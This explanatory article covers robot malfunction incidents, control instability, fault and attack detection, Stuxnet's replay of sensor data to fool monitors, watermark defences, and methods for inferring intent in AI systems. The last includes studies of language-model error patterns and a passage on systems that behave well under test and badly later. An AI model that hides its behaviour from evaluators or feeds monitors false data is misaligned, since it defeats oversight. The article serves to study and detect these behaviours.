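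A similar video had circulated in May 2025. It appears to show a Unitree H1, a larger model, flailing at two workers in a Chinese factory while tethered by the head. heise online's *Malfunction* says that robots are normally hung from a frame in testing and that a programming error probably caused the movement. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* repeats a YouTube channel's suggestion that the tether made the robot register a fall and overcorrect. Infobae, apparently describing the same footage, reports that the technicians entered a command that had no effect at first, and that the arms began to flail seconds later. Unitree had not commented on the cause when TechSpot covered the video.

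Missing floor contact explains this case less well. TechSpot describes the robot walking forward as it flailed, so its feet were probably on the ground. According to Boing Boing (2025), the robot stopped moving once a worker pulled the crane back and it hung in the air. If lost contact had caused the flailing, lifting the robot should have made the flailing worse. However, heise online reports that an engineer switched the robot off, which could also explain why it stopped.

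Such movements are dangerous whatever their cause. The H1's joints can produce up to 360 newton-metres of torque, according to New Atlas. That is a force of 900 newtons at 40 cm from the joint, roughly the weight of a 90 kg person.

### How delay makes a correction too strong

A robot can also become unstable with every part in working order, simply because its corrections arrive late. The smallest example needs only one number, the robot's deviation x(k) from its proper position at step k. At each step, the controller measures the deviation and subtracts a fraction K of it, called the gain:

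x(k+1) = x(k) − K x(k) = (1 − K) x(k)

Each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − K. The deviation shrinks toward zero if that factor is between −1 and 1, so K must be between 0 and 2. At K = 1, the controller removes the whole deviation in one step. At K = 1.5, it overshoots every time, but each overshoot is half the size of the last.

Now suppose the measurement is one step old when the controller uses it:

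x(k+1) = x(k) − K x(k−1)

The table follows a robot that somebody pushes 10 cm out of position at step 1. Before that, its deviation was zero.

| Step | K = 1.1, no delay | K = 0.5, delay | K = 1, delay | K = 1.1, delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | −1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 5 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −10 | −12 |
| 5 | 0 | −2.5 | −10 | −10.9 |
| 6 | 0 | −2.5 | 0 | 2.3 |
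| 7 | 0 | −1.25 | 10 | 14.3 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 11.8 |

At K = 1, the delayed controller keeps pushing for a step after the robot has reached its proper position, so the robot overshoots. The same thing happens on the way back. The robot repeats this cycle every six steps and never settles. At K = 1.1, the swings grow.

To find out how fast they grow, try a solution in which each step multiplies the deviation by a constant z. Substituting x(k) = z^k gives

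z² − z + K = 0

For K above 1/4, the two solutions are complex numbers, which represent an oscillation. Their product is K and both have size √K, so the swing changes by a factor of √K at each step. At K = 1.1, √K is about 1.049, so the swing grows by nearly 5% a step. A controller that runs 50 times a second would enlarge it about elevenfold in one second. Because the swing grows whenever K is above 1, one step of delay has halved the range of safe gains, from 0–2 to 0–1.

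Longer delays produce slower swings, which look more like a person's movements. With a delay of five steps, a tenth of a second in this robot, the limit on K falls to about 0.28. At that limit, the robot swings back and forth once every 22 steps, or 0.44 seconds, and each forward swing brings its arm towards anyone standing in front of it.

Unlike in this example, gravity pulls a real robot further over as it leans, and its motors have limited strength. Either its swings eventually level off at a size the motors can sustain, or the robot falls.

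### Comparing the readings with a model

Engineers can detect many of these problems by having software predict what each sensor should report. The software starts from the robot's last known state and the commands sent to its motors, and a model of the body gives the next reading. Subtracting the prediction ŷ from the actual reading y gives the residual:

r(k) = y(k) − ŷ(k)

In a healthy robot, the residual stays near zero apart from noise. The software raises an alarm when the residual passes a threshold. If the model predicts a knee angle of 30.0° and the sensor measures 30.4°, the residual is 0.4°, within a threshold of 1.5°. A reading of 37° would set off the alarm.

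One residual shows that something is wrong, but not which part is responsible, so engineers isolate the fault with several residuals that depend on different parts. For example, one compares the tilt sensor's reading with the tilt that the measured joint angles imply if the foot is flat on the floor. A second compares the reading from the knee's angle sensor with the angle that the motor commands should have produced, and a third compares the force under the foot with the expected load.

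| Cause | Tilt residual | Knee residual | Foot-force residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty tilt sensor | Large | Small | Small |
| Faulty knee angle sensor | Large | Large | Small |
| Weak knee motor | Small | Large | Small |
| Faulty foot-force sensor | Small | Small | Large |
| Foot off the floor | Large | Large | Large |

Each cause has its own pattern here, but a push that bends the knee while the foot stays flat can produce the same pattern as a weak motor for a fraction of a second. Someone who falsifies a sensor's readings can also imitate a broken sensor, so a matching pattern doesn't prove that the cause was accidental.

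Choosing the threshold again means trading misses against false alarms. If the knee sensor's noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5°, a threshold of 1.5° gives a false alarm on 0.27% of readings. At 50 readings a second, that is 486 false alarms an hour. Requiring three large residuals in a row would reduce this to about one every 280 hours if the noise in successive readings were independent, which it often isn't. It would also make the software miss any spike that lasted only one or two readings.

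Errors in the model don't average out. A robot that holds a 2 kg box 30 cm from its shoulder needs about 6 newton-metres of extra torque at the shoulder. If the model leaves out the box, the software may mistake the load for a weak motor. Raising the threshold stops the false alarm, but the software then misses a motor that really has lost 6 newton-metres.

When a neural network controls the robot, there is usually no simple formula for the command it ought to give. The robot's body still obeys ordinary mechanics, so an investigator can use residuals to check whether the motors carried out the commands. If the robot stored the network's inputs, the investigator can also rerun the network on them. If the new commands match the recorded ones, that is good evidence that the network issued them. A mismatch suggests that the recorded commands came from somewhere else or that the record is incomplete.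 But a match doesn't show that a command was sensible, and the hanging robot's network might well pass this test.

### Separating an unstable loop from a commanded kick

Residuals alone don't distinguish instability from a deliberate kick. A commanded kick can leave all the residuals small because the model receives the same commands as the motors. An unstable control loop can also leave them small if every part works and only the gain is too high. An investigator therefore also needs to know where the commands came from and how they relate to the robot's lean.

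| Measurement or test | Unstable balance loop | Stored kick routine | Operator steering the limbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the movement | Grows out of a disturbance | Starts when software selects the routine | Follows messages from a controller |
| Motor commands | Follow the measured lean, with a lag | Follow a stored sequence | Follow the operator's inputs |
| Repeating the episode | Varies with the push | Nearly the same joint movements each time | Varies with the operator |
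| Lowering the balance gain | Often shrinks the swings | Leaves the commanded kick in place | Leaves the operator's commands in place |
| Disconnecting the remote link | Makes no difference | Makes no difference once the routine is running | Stops new commands |

Lowering the gain is a useful test because it changes the suspected cause directly. In the example with one step of delay, lowering it from 1.1 to 0.5 makes a growing swing die out within a few steps. The investigator should run the test with the robot in a loose harness and its feet on the floor, since hanging it clear of the floor could cause the problem being tested for.

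A stored kick produces the same joint movements whether an operator pressed a button or the robot's software selected the routine after sensing a push, so identifying what started it could require a record of the operator's inputs. Keeping such a record is technically possible, since Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* describes driving a G1 with a joystick or with controllers for the arms and recording the session.

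A single episode can also contain both kinds of movement. At a martial-arts show in Urumqi, China, a few weeks before the Saratov video, a humanoid robot performed a spinning kick and hit a child in the stomach. It then wobbled, regained its balance and carried on with the show, according to TSN's *В Росії робот влаштував бійку з покупцем*. The kick was apparently part of the performance and the wobble was balance control, so both can be explained without assuming that the robot aimed at the child.

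The evidence from Saratov favours a kick routine or an operator over an unstable balance loop. The robot reportedly paused after the push, took up a recognisable stance and moved towards the man. A failing balance loop would more likely have thrown it about at once or made it fall. It is much less clear what started the kicks. Software might have been set to respond to a push, but a robot that can fight won't necessarily respond to every push. *Опасные развлечения* (Jin, 2026) reports that later that month the head of Xiaomi tried to knock over a Unitree robot, which can fight but did not hit back. Tom's Guide suggests that the employee who touched Syoma's back may have pressed a button that started the fight mode. He may also have been trying to steady the robot or reach its power button.

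## Accidental fault or deliberate interference

Suppose the care robot's software raises an alarm because the elbow sensor's reading is 7° away from the model's prediction. A worn sensor could cause that difference, and so could an intruder who adds 7° to every reading before it reaches the controller. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about power grids, where anomaly detectors detect an abnormality but not its cause.

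The difference between an accidental fault and deliberate interference affects whether operators keep a system running, as well as how they repair it. Zhang, Keliris and colleagues point out in *Identification of Sensor Replay Attacks and Physical Faults for Cyber-Physical Systems* that operators can sometimes ignore a small sensor fault, but an attack on the same sensor may require them to shut down the whole process.

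### Why faults and intruders leave different patterns

Unrelated parts rarely fail together. If a robot's elbow sensor and camera each fail independently on one day in 10,000, both will fail on the same day about once in 270,000 years. An intruder who controls the computer that handles both signals can falsify them together at any time. Simultaneous errors in unrelated parts are therefore evidence of interference, although a failing power supply or a bad software update can also disturb several parts at once.

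A worn part also distorts one reading without changing the others that physical laws connect to it. Suppose a pipe carries 100 litres a minute and splits into two branches carrying 60 and 40. If a faulty meter on the main pipe reads 110, the measured flow in no longer equals the measured flow out, and a simple check reveals the 10-litre discrepancy. An intruder can avoid that discrepancy by raising the main reading to 110 and the first branch's reading to 70, since 70 + 40 = 110.

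The same trick works in any system whose readings y depend on its state x through a known matrix C. An intruder who adds Cd to the readings produces

Cx + Cd = C(x + d)

A healthy system in the state x + d would give exactly these readings, so a check that only compares the sensors with each other finds nothing. A fault would produce this combination only by coincidence, but an intruder can also choose to imitate a fault.

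Comparing results from two computers may not reveal tampering if one intruder can reach both. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes sabotage software from 2005 that introduced small, systematic errors into the results of engineering and physics programs. Repeating a calculation on a second computer would normally expose such an error, but the software also spread across the local network, which made the second computer more likely to give the same wrong answer. If a part later broke, an engineer with two matching calculations would have had good reason to blame the material.

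### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malicious software that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The security industry became aware of it in 2010. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs the attackers' aims from Stuxnet's code.

The plant enriched uranium in gas centrifuges, whose rotors spin at 63,000 revolutions a minute. Its IR-1 centrifuges broke often, and Iran had designed the plant to keep running when they did. If a centrifuge began to vibrate, a protection system closed the valves around it and the others kept running. If several closures raised the gas pressure, an exhaust valve released the excess gas.

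The earlier version of Stuxnet took over the controllers of this protection system. It recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and replayed them to the controller in a loop. This is a replay attack, in which an attacker gives a monitor old, normal-looking data instead of live data. The controller's own program and any automatic alarms kept running on the old readings, and the control room screens would have shown a normal process.

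Stuxnet closed valves so that gas kept flowing into the centrifuges but could not get out. Separate devices controlled the exhaust valves and would have opened them as the pressure rose. Langner thinks, with some uncertainty, that Stuxnet prevented this by changing the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that these devices treated any pressure as normal.

The attack stopped before the gas turned solid. Solidification would have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once and given Iranian engineers an obvious event to investigate. Langner infers that the attackers wanted to strain the rotors so that they would break early, perhaps long after the attack ended. An engineer would then have found a broken rotor in a centrifuge model known for breaking. Since poor equipment and sabotage can both break rotors, this would have been little help in telling which was the cause.

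A second version, from 2009, attacked the rotors by changing their speed. It ran them at 84,600 revolutions a minute for 15 minutes, which raised the stress from spinning by about 80%, because that stress grows with the square of the speed. A month later it slowed them almost to a stop and then sped them up again, which took them through speeds at which they vibrate and can break.

Communications of the ACM describes the replay as one of the worm's most devious moves. Langner says that it did not accompany the speed attack, although many accounts assume that it did. The second version suspended the controller's normal program, which stopped the program from updating the speeds in its memory. Any screen that took its figures from that memory would have kept showing the speed from before the attack. Rotor speed is normally constant, so a frozen number would have looked right.

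The extent of Stuxnet's damage is uncertain. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, report that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. This was more than they expected even for the IR-1, a model whose troubles observers had often blamed on mechanical or operational problems. Albright and his co-authors thought Stuxnet could explain the losses, but Langner cautions that no outsider knows how many controllers it infected and that the plant's problems in 2009 could have had another cause. If Stuxnet was responsible, the dates fit the speed attack better, so the best-known damage may not have involved replay.

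A measurement that bypassed the infected controllers could have exposed either attack. Langner suggests that staff could have heard the rotors slow down if they had taken off their ear protection. The 21-second loop was also detectable because it repeated the same sensor noise 171 times an hour, and real noise does not repeat. Software that compared each reading with the one 21 seconds earlier would have found a perfect match every time. But an attacker with a longer recording can make such repetition much harder to notice.

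### Testing for a replay with a watermark

Engineers can test for replayed sensor readings without waiting for the recording to repeat. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (2018) describes adding a small random signal, called a watermark, to the commands and checking whether the readings respond to it, as a live sensor's would. An old recording doesn't, because it contains only the response to whatever random signal the system was using when the attacker made it.

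In a simple example, the software adds w(k) to the command at step k, choosing +1 or −1 at random each time. A live sensor reports

y(k) = 0.5 w(k) + n(k)

where n(k) is noise with a standard deviation of 1. In any single reading, the noise is larger than the response. Over 100 readings, the software can multiply each reading by its watermark and take the average:

c = (1/100) Σ w(k) y(k)

Since w(k)² is always 1, each product equals 0.5 plus noise. The average is therefore about 0.5, with a standard error of 1/√100 = 0.1.

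If a bias fault adds 2 to every sensor reading, the average reading shifts to 2, but the sensor still responds to the watermark, so c stays near 0.5. The software has to subtract the average reading before computing c, because otherwise a slight excess of +1s over −1s would add some of the bias to c. In a replayed recording, the readings follow an old watermark, which agrees with the current one about half the time, so the products cancel and c is close to 0, with a standard error of about 0.11.

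| Source of the readings | Average product c | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy live sensor | About 0.5 | About 0 |
| Live sensor with a bias of 2 | About 0.5 | About 2 |
| Replayed recording | About 0 | About 0 |
| Live sensor on a jammed motor | About 0 | About 0 |

With a threshold of 0.25, the test would wrongly flag a live sensor about 0.6% of the time and miss a replay about 1.3% of the time. At 50 commands a second, the test takes two seconds. Some engineers instead use the correlation coefficient, which is also divided by the spread of the readings and is about 0.45 for the healthy sensor.

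A low value of c can't distinguish a replayed recording from a jammed motor, because in both cases the readings don't respond to the current commands. If the software has stored its past watermarks, an investigator can compare the suspect readings with those too. A replayed recording will match the watermark in use when the attacker made it, whereas readings from a jammed motor will match none. A day of commands at 50 a second has 4.3 million possible starting points, so some stretches of 100 readings would match by chance. With 400 readings, a chance match would almost never score above 0.35, and a true match would still score near 0.5.

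Many designs apply the test to the residual. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) gives an example in which the prediction already includes the watermark's expected effect. A live sensor's residual is then uncorrelated with the watermark, so a correlation indicates a replay. In the example above, the average product of watermark and residual would be about 0 for live data and −0.5 for replayed data.

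A stronger watermark gives a faster answer but disturbs the system more. Doubling it in this example would cut the number of readings needed to about a third but double the size of the unwanted movement, which matters if the arm is holding a cup of hot tea. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) treats the choice as an optimisation problem, in which the designer weighs better detection against worse control performance.

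The watermark also has to stay secret, because an intruder who can read the outgoing commands can add the expected response, 0.5 w(k), to the old recording and pass the test. Stuxnet's code sat between the controller's program and the plant's equipment, so it could have read any watermark the program added. The fixed 21-second loop would still have failed a check on a separate, uninfected computer that knew the watermark, but the attackers could have adapted. Some attacks leave no trace in the measurements a monitor receives.

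### Separating a replay from a biased sensor after the alarm

Zhang and colleagues use the word "watermark" differently. Their method starts after a detector has raised an alarm and the engineers have removed any watermark used for detection. Their watermark is a signal that the software calculates for internal use and never sends to the motors. It uses how the gap between the reported and true readings changes over time.

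With a constant bias, the gap stays the same. In a replay, the controller receives the same readings as it did during the recording, so it sends the same commands. The real system now and the recorded system then differ only in their starting states. From the moment of detection, T_d, the gap between their readings is

a(t) = C e^(A(t − T_d)) θ

Here θ is the difference between the two states at T_d, A describes how the system changes when left to itself, and C converts states into readings. If deviations in the system halve every second, a replay gap of 8 units shrinks to 4, 2 and 1 over the next three seconds, while a bias of 8 units stays at 8.

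Nobody can observe this gap directly because the true reading is missing, so the method runs two estimators side by side. One assumes a replay and fits a gap that follows the equation, and the other assumes a constant bias. Each calculates how the replay or bias would have changed the readings, subtracts that effect from the estimated change and compares the remainder with a threshold. A remainder above the threshold rules out that explanation. After a false alarm, neither remainder should exceed its threshold, and the method does not identify a cause.

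Zhang and colleagues simulated one replay and one fault, in which two sensors acquired biases of 12 and 13 units. The method ruled out the wrong explanation both times. This shows that the idea can work, but the conditions were favourable: the engineers had an exact linear model, there were no outside disturbances, and only one of two known problems could occur. The replay and the fault must also produce patterns different enough to tell apart. In a system where deviations neither grow nor fade, a replay gap is constant, so it looks just like a sensor bias.

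*Discrimination between Replay Attacks and Sensor Faults for Cyber-Physical Systems*, by the same team, notes that attackers generally use replays to conceal something else. At Natanz, the replay hid the closed valves. An engineer who finds that the care robot's elbow readings are a recording should immediately ask what the elbow was doing while the recording played.

### Comparing copies of the same reading

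Another approach is to trace a reading through the system to see where it changes. Ahsan and colleagues do this for software that manages solar panels, batteries and other small power sources. Each measurement leaves records at the measuring device, in the network traffic and in the log of the program that uses it. The table shows how an analyst would interpret three of their test cases.

| Value at the device | Value in network traffic | Value in the program's log | Analyst's conclusion |
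|---|---|---|---|
| 1,972,302 | 1,972,302 | 1,972,302 | Fault |
| 1,156,740 | 1,430,308 | 1,430,308 | False data injected |
| 1,972,302 | 1,896,739 | 1,896,739 | False data injected |

In the first case, all three records show the same value, far outside the normal range, which suggests that something is wrong with the equipment. In the second, the value changes between the device and the network. The method can also locate tampering inside the program, when the readings going in are normal but the program's later values differ from what those readings should produce.

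Ahsan and colleagues designed the third case to make their method fail. The equipment has a real fault, and an attacker slightly alters the value in transit to mislead the investigation. The analyst correctly detects the tampering but wrongly concludes that it caused the failure.

The method can also make the opposite mistake. If someone falsified a reading at the sensor, before the first record, all three copies would agree and the method would suggest a fault. It's hard to say how often either mistake would happen in practice, because the five test cases use invented events and Ahsan and colleagues give no accuracy figure. The method also needs an experienced analyst to choose which paths through the program to examine.

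### Classifiers trained on faults and attacks

Engineers can train software on labelled examples of faults and attacks instead of writing rules. Abukhousa, Afroz and colleagues (2025), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd*, compared 12 such classifiers on a detailed simulation of a microgrid, a small power network with its own solar panels and batteries. The training data covered 22 seconds, with 4,800 samples a second, and included normal operation, 11 kinds of electrical fault and six attacks. Four of the attacks changed the ratio that a measuring device uses to scale current or voltage, and the other two falsified the GPS signal to a device.

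The two best classifiers, a random forest and a neural network, labelled 99.88% of test samples correctly. That figure probably overstates their accuracy, because the team apparently drew the test samples, a fifth of the total, from throughout the same recording as the training data. A test sample could therefore have a near-identical neighbour in the training data, taken a fifth of a millisecond earlier.

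A harder test used a separate six-second stream containing three faults and two attacks. The classifiers could leave samples unlabelled when their confidence was below 60%. The random forest labelled only 48.7% of the stream, but all its labels during the five events were correct. The neural network labelled 98.8% of the stream and 99.69% of the event samples correctly, but it took about 60 milliseconds on average, too slow for protective equipment that has to act within 50.

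The review *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) lists another classifier trained on electrical faults and on false commands to disconnect equipment. The classifier's accuracy was above 98% with two classes and above 94% with several.

None of these classifiers detects intent, because their labels record how the researchers produced the training data. If a technician mistakenly entered the wrong ratio in a measuring device, the readings would be the same as in the simulated attack, and a well-trained classifier would classify the mistake as an attack.

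The accuracy figures also don't measure how well the classifiers handle a new kind of attack, because all five events in the stream were of kinds they had seen in training. A classifier with 18 labels has to give an unfamiliar attack one of those labels or decline to answer, and a neural network can assign high confidence to data unlike anything it was trained on. Abukhousa and colleagues note that even a change in the grid's layout typically requires retraining. A better test would leave one kind of attack, such as the false GPS signal, out of the training data and then count how often the classifier labeled it a fault. There seems to be little published evidence of this sort.

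Because attacks are rare, even a classifier that coped with new attacks could give mostly false warnings. Suppose it labels 99% of faults and 99% of attacks correctly, and one anomaly in a thousand is an attack. Out of 100,000 anomalies, it would correctly identify 99 of the 100 attacks but also label 999 faults as attacks, so only about 9% of its attack warnings would be genuine. An anomaly that triggered a warning would still be about 90 times as likely to be an attack as the average anomaly, which would justify examining the network but not announcing a break-in.

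## What it means for a machine to act on purpose

If an intruder moved the care robot's arm, investigators can look for his purpose in his messages or ask him. Neither will help if the arm moved because of something the robot's software learned in training. Some older AI programs had their beliefs, desires and intentions written explicitly into the code, as Cano Córdoba explains in *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), so an investigator could read them. A trained neural network has no such record, so investigators have to infer any purpose from its behaviour.

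Researchers look for three kinds of evidence that a system acted on purpose. Such a system should get much the same result each time, and its actions should be close to the most effective way of getting it. If the result was harmful, it also matters whether the system knew that nobody wanted it. But a machine with no purpose can produce any one of these kinds of evidence.

### Consistent and scattered errors

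Suppose two machines should each output 0. In four runs, one gives 3, 3, 3, 3 and the other gives 3, −3, 3, −3. The average squared error is 9 for both, although they behave very differently. Statisticians separate the two cases by splitting the error:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

The bias is the average output minus the target. The variance is the average squared distance of the outputs from their own average. The steady machine's outputs average 3, so its squared bias is 9 and its variance is 0. The alternating machine's outputs average 0, so its squared bias is 0 and its variance is 9. A machine that gave 1, 5, 1, 5 would have both, with a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 4.

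Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply this split to language models. They argue that a model in steady pursuit of the wrong goal should make errors that are mostly bias. A model that is a "hot mess", taking actions that further no goal, should make errors that are mostly variance. Their measure is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

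It is 0 for the steady machine, 1 for the alternating one and 4/13, or about 0.31, for the mixed one.

A machine can have low error-incoherence without acting on purpose. If a worn elbow sensor sticks, the care robot's arm may stop in the same wrong place every time, which would give it an error-incoherence of 0.

A high value doesn't rule out a purpose either. Suppose 3 and −3 mean that the arm stops 3 decimetres to the right or left of the middle of the woman's chair. If the arm always goes to the side on which she tries to get up, the error in its position is all variance, yet she stays in the chair every time. An investigator who recorded whether she got up would find an error that is all bias. Choosing what to record therefore requires a guess about the goal.

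### Longer reasoning and larger models

In classical statistics, the variance usually comes from training a model several times. Hägele and colleagues instead ran each trained model on the same question, usually at least 30 times, with a different random seed each time. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about the models' attitudes to AI risk. The team did this work in summer 2025, and AI companies have since released much stronger models.

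The clearest result is that when the team sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them, error-incoherence rose with length in every setting. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so they also compared attempts at the same question. Errors were much more scattered in attempts with more reasoning than the median for that question than in shorter attempts, although the two groups were about equally accurate. Software repairs with more actions showed the same pattern.

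Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, were more accurate on general-knowledge questions of every difficulty. As size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and more scattered on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues describe the latter trend as noisy.

They also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they improved more quickly at identifying the right target than at reaching it reliably.

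Averaging several answers makes errors less scattered. If the squared bias is 1 and the variance is 4, the error-incoherence is 80%. Averaging four independent answers cuts the variance to 1 without changing the bias, so the error-incoherence falls to 50%. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the effect with averages of up to 32 answers from o4-mini, but they note that averaging is impractical for actions in the world, which usually can't be undone.

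They conclude that advanced AI's failures at complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a stable goal. If that is right, an investigator of a long task that went wrong should start with a lower estimate of the probability that an unwanted goal caused the failure.

### Disputes over the measure

The paper drew criticism within weeks. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, objects that its technical measure has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by incoherence. By that measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost perfectly "incoherent" even though it hardly ever errs, and a broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly "coherent". One of the paper's authors accepted the point about the broken model. Another agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested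 "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The current version uses "error-incoherence".

RobertM also separates a lack of ability from a tendency to misbehave. A model that never learned a chemical reaction may choose the same wrong answer every time, and the measure would count this as bias, as it would a hidden goal. The objection is sound and limits what an investigator can conclude from bias alone.

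Another dispute concerns systems that behave well under test and badly later. RobertM argues that such a system could look scattered and friendly for as long as anyone was measuring it. The author replies that its failures are bias-dominated, because it consistently achieves an outcome nobody wanted. This classification holds only if the measurements include the times it misbehaves, which an investigator who has only test results can't assume.

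RobertM reads most of the results as showing that larger models' errors were at least as consistent as smaller models'. The author replied that smarter systems made more scattered errors in two of the three settings. But one of those was a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals and organisations by their own impressions. The team revised its summary to describe the relationship between model size and consistency as uneven, which seems fair. Knowing the size of a robot's model therefore helps little in deciding why its arm moved.

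*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* challenges the stronger finding about length. A long chain of plausible reasoning may be able to justify more of the available answers than a short one, whatever model produces it. Longer attempts at the same question would then scatter more because of the question. Length and scatter would still be correlated, but the correlation would be weaker evidence about the models. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that scattered errors can have at least three mechanisms, each with its own remedy.

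A commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that in some games the best strategy is random. A perfect player of rock, paper, scissors makes its moves as unpredictable as it can because it is trying to win.

### How well the actions serve an outcome

A robot arm with a stuck sensor and one that blocks a woman on purpose may both stop in front of her every day. If she moves her chair, only the purposeful arm will follow her. One way to measure this difference is to compare how well the machine's actions serve an outcome with how well everything else it could have done would serve it.

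Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, turn this into a number called the intention quotient:

ρ = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

P_agent is the probability that the outcome occurs if the machine follows its program. P_max and P_min are the highest and lowest probabilities that any program could achieve from the same position. A quotient of 1 means the machine could not have done more to bring about the outcome, and 0 means it could not have done more to prevent it.

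Suppose the woman stays in her chair with probability 0.75 when the robot acts as it does. The most obstructive program possible would raise this to 0.8, and the most helpful would lower it to 0.1. The quotient is

(0.75 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.65 / 0.7 ≈ 0.93

The denominator, 0.7, is the scope of agency, which measures how much the machine's choices could affect the outcome. On an evening when the woman is asleep, the three probabilities might be 0.979, 0.98 and 0.96. The quotient is then 0.95, slightly higher than before, but the scope of agency is only 0.02. She would almost certainly have stayed in her chair whatever the robot did, so the high quotient is very weak evidence.

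Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the quotient over the moments of an incident, giving more weight to moments with more scope. If an early moment has a quotient of 0.9 and a scope of 0.8, and a late one has a quotient of 0.1 and a scope of 0.05, the weighted average is about 0.85. A last-second attempt to stop hardly improves the score because it can no longer change much.

### A car that hits a pedestrian

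Cano Córdoba and colleagues tried the method on a simulated accident. A car approaches a crosswalk on a slippery road, a parked truck hides a pedestrian, and the car hits the pedestrian as he crosses. Their model of the scene has about 120,000 states. They required an average scope of at least 0.5 before drawing any conclusion. They counted a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence that the car acted to bring about the collision, and 0.25 or less as evidence that it didn't.

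The accident itself was inconclusive. The car's quotient was 0.73, but the scope of agency was only 0.18, because no driving program could have changed the outcome much on that road with the truck in the way.

The software therefore generated variations on the accident, all ending in a collision. It changed how slippery the road was, where the slippery stretch lay, how cautious the pedestrian was, and whether the truck was there. With better grip or a clear view, the car had more chance to avoid the pedestrian, but it still behaved much like a program built to hit him. After 20 variations, the quotient averaged 0.84 and the scope reached 0.50, just enough for a finding of intentional behaviour.

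The table compares this car's program, A, with two others in the same scenario. The values for A come from a separate run and differ slightly.

| Program | Scenarios examined | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intent to hit the pedestrian |
| B | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
| C | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence of no such intent |

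The three programs were hard to tell apart in the original accident, where none of them could do much, so it helps to examine slight variations of an incident as well as the incident itself.

The findings depend on the analyst's choices, such as which programs to include in the comparison. Cano Córdoba and colleagues left out cars that stop when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, since a car that never moves is safe but useless. In the care robot's case, an analyst might decide that the most obstructive program could also lock the chair's wheels, which would raise P_max from 0.8 to 1. The quotient would then fall from 0.93 to 0.72, below the threshold for intent, even though the robot's behaviour had not changed.

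The method also needs an accurate model of everything relevant in the surroundings. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that such models are often unavailable. The machine's program must be in a form that gives an action for each state of the model, so a neural network would first have to be translated into that form. For the care robot, somebody would also have to estimate how likely the woman is to get up after each possible movement of the arm.

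Even with a perfect model, a high quotient can come from a side effect. A driving program rewarded in training for fast arrival, with no penalty for hitting people, would rarely brake at a crosswalk, so it might score almost as high for collisions as a program that aimed at pedestrians. Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only incomplete evidence of intent, partly for this reason and partly because their method can't show what the machine believed about its surroundings.

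A 2023 definition by Kenton and colleagues suggests how to distinguish an aim from a side effect. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) restates it informally, describing agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if they were aware that their decisions affected the world differently. Suppose each collision began to delay the car by ten minutes. A program that pursued speed would learn to avoid pedestrians, while one that pursued collisions would keep hitting them. Researchers use much the same idea to test for a particular motive in a language model.

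A high quotient also doesn't show whose purpose the machine served. If an operator steered the arm to keep the woman in her chair, the robot's movements would score just as high.

### Agents, devices and the intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached the problem by looking at how people predict behaviour. In the physical stance, they predict what a thing will do from its material and the laws of physics. In the intentional stance, they treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will do what makes sense given its beliefs and desires. On this view, the intentional stance is justified when it predicts well, without anyone first having to find a desire inside the machine.

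Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case because "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple descriptions of it. For a strong Go program, the goal of winning is a far shorter description than the list of numbers in its network, even if the program only reacts to each position without looking ahead.

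Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. They call a system a device when it is described by a rule that links inputs to outputs, and an agent when it is described by a goal. They moved a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and asked which description fitted its path better.

The device rules could depend only on the triangle's last move and what was in front of it, which still allows about 280 trillion fixed rules. The agents headed for one of the balloons and usually took one of the best available steps. The device and agent descriptions each started with a probability of 50%. The misfit in the table is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a description gives to the whole path, so a lower value means a better fit.

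| Path of the triangle | Misfit as device | Misfit as agent | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Almost 0% |
| Turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Almost 0% |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 99.9% |
| To a balloon by a long detour | 83.5 | 72.0 | Almost 100% |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Almost 100% |
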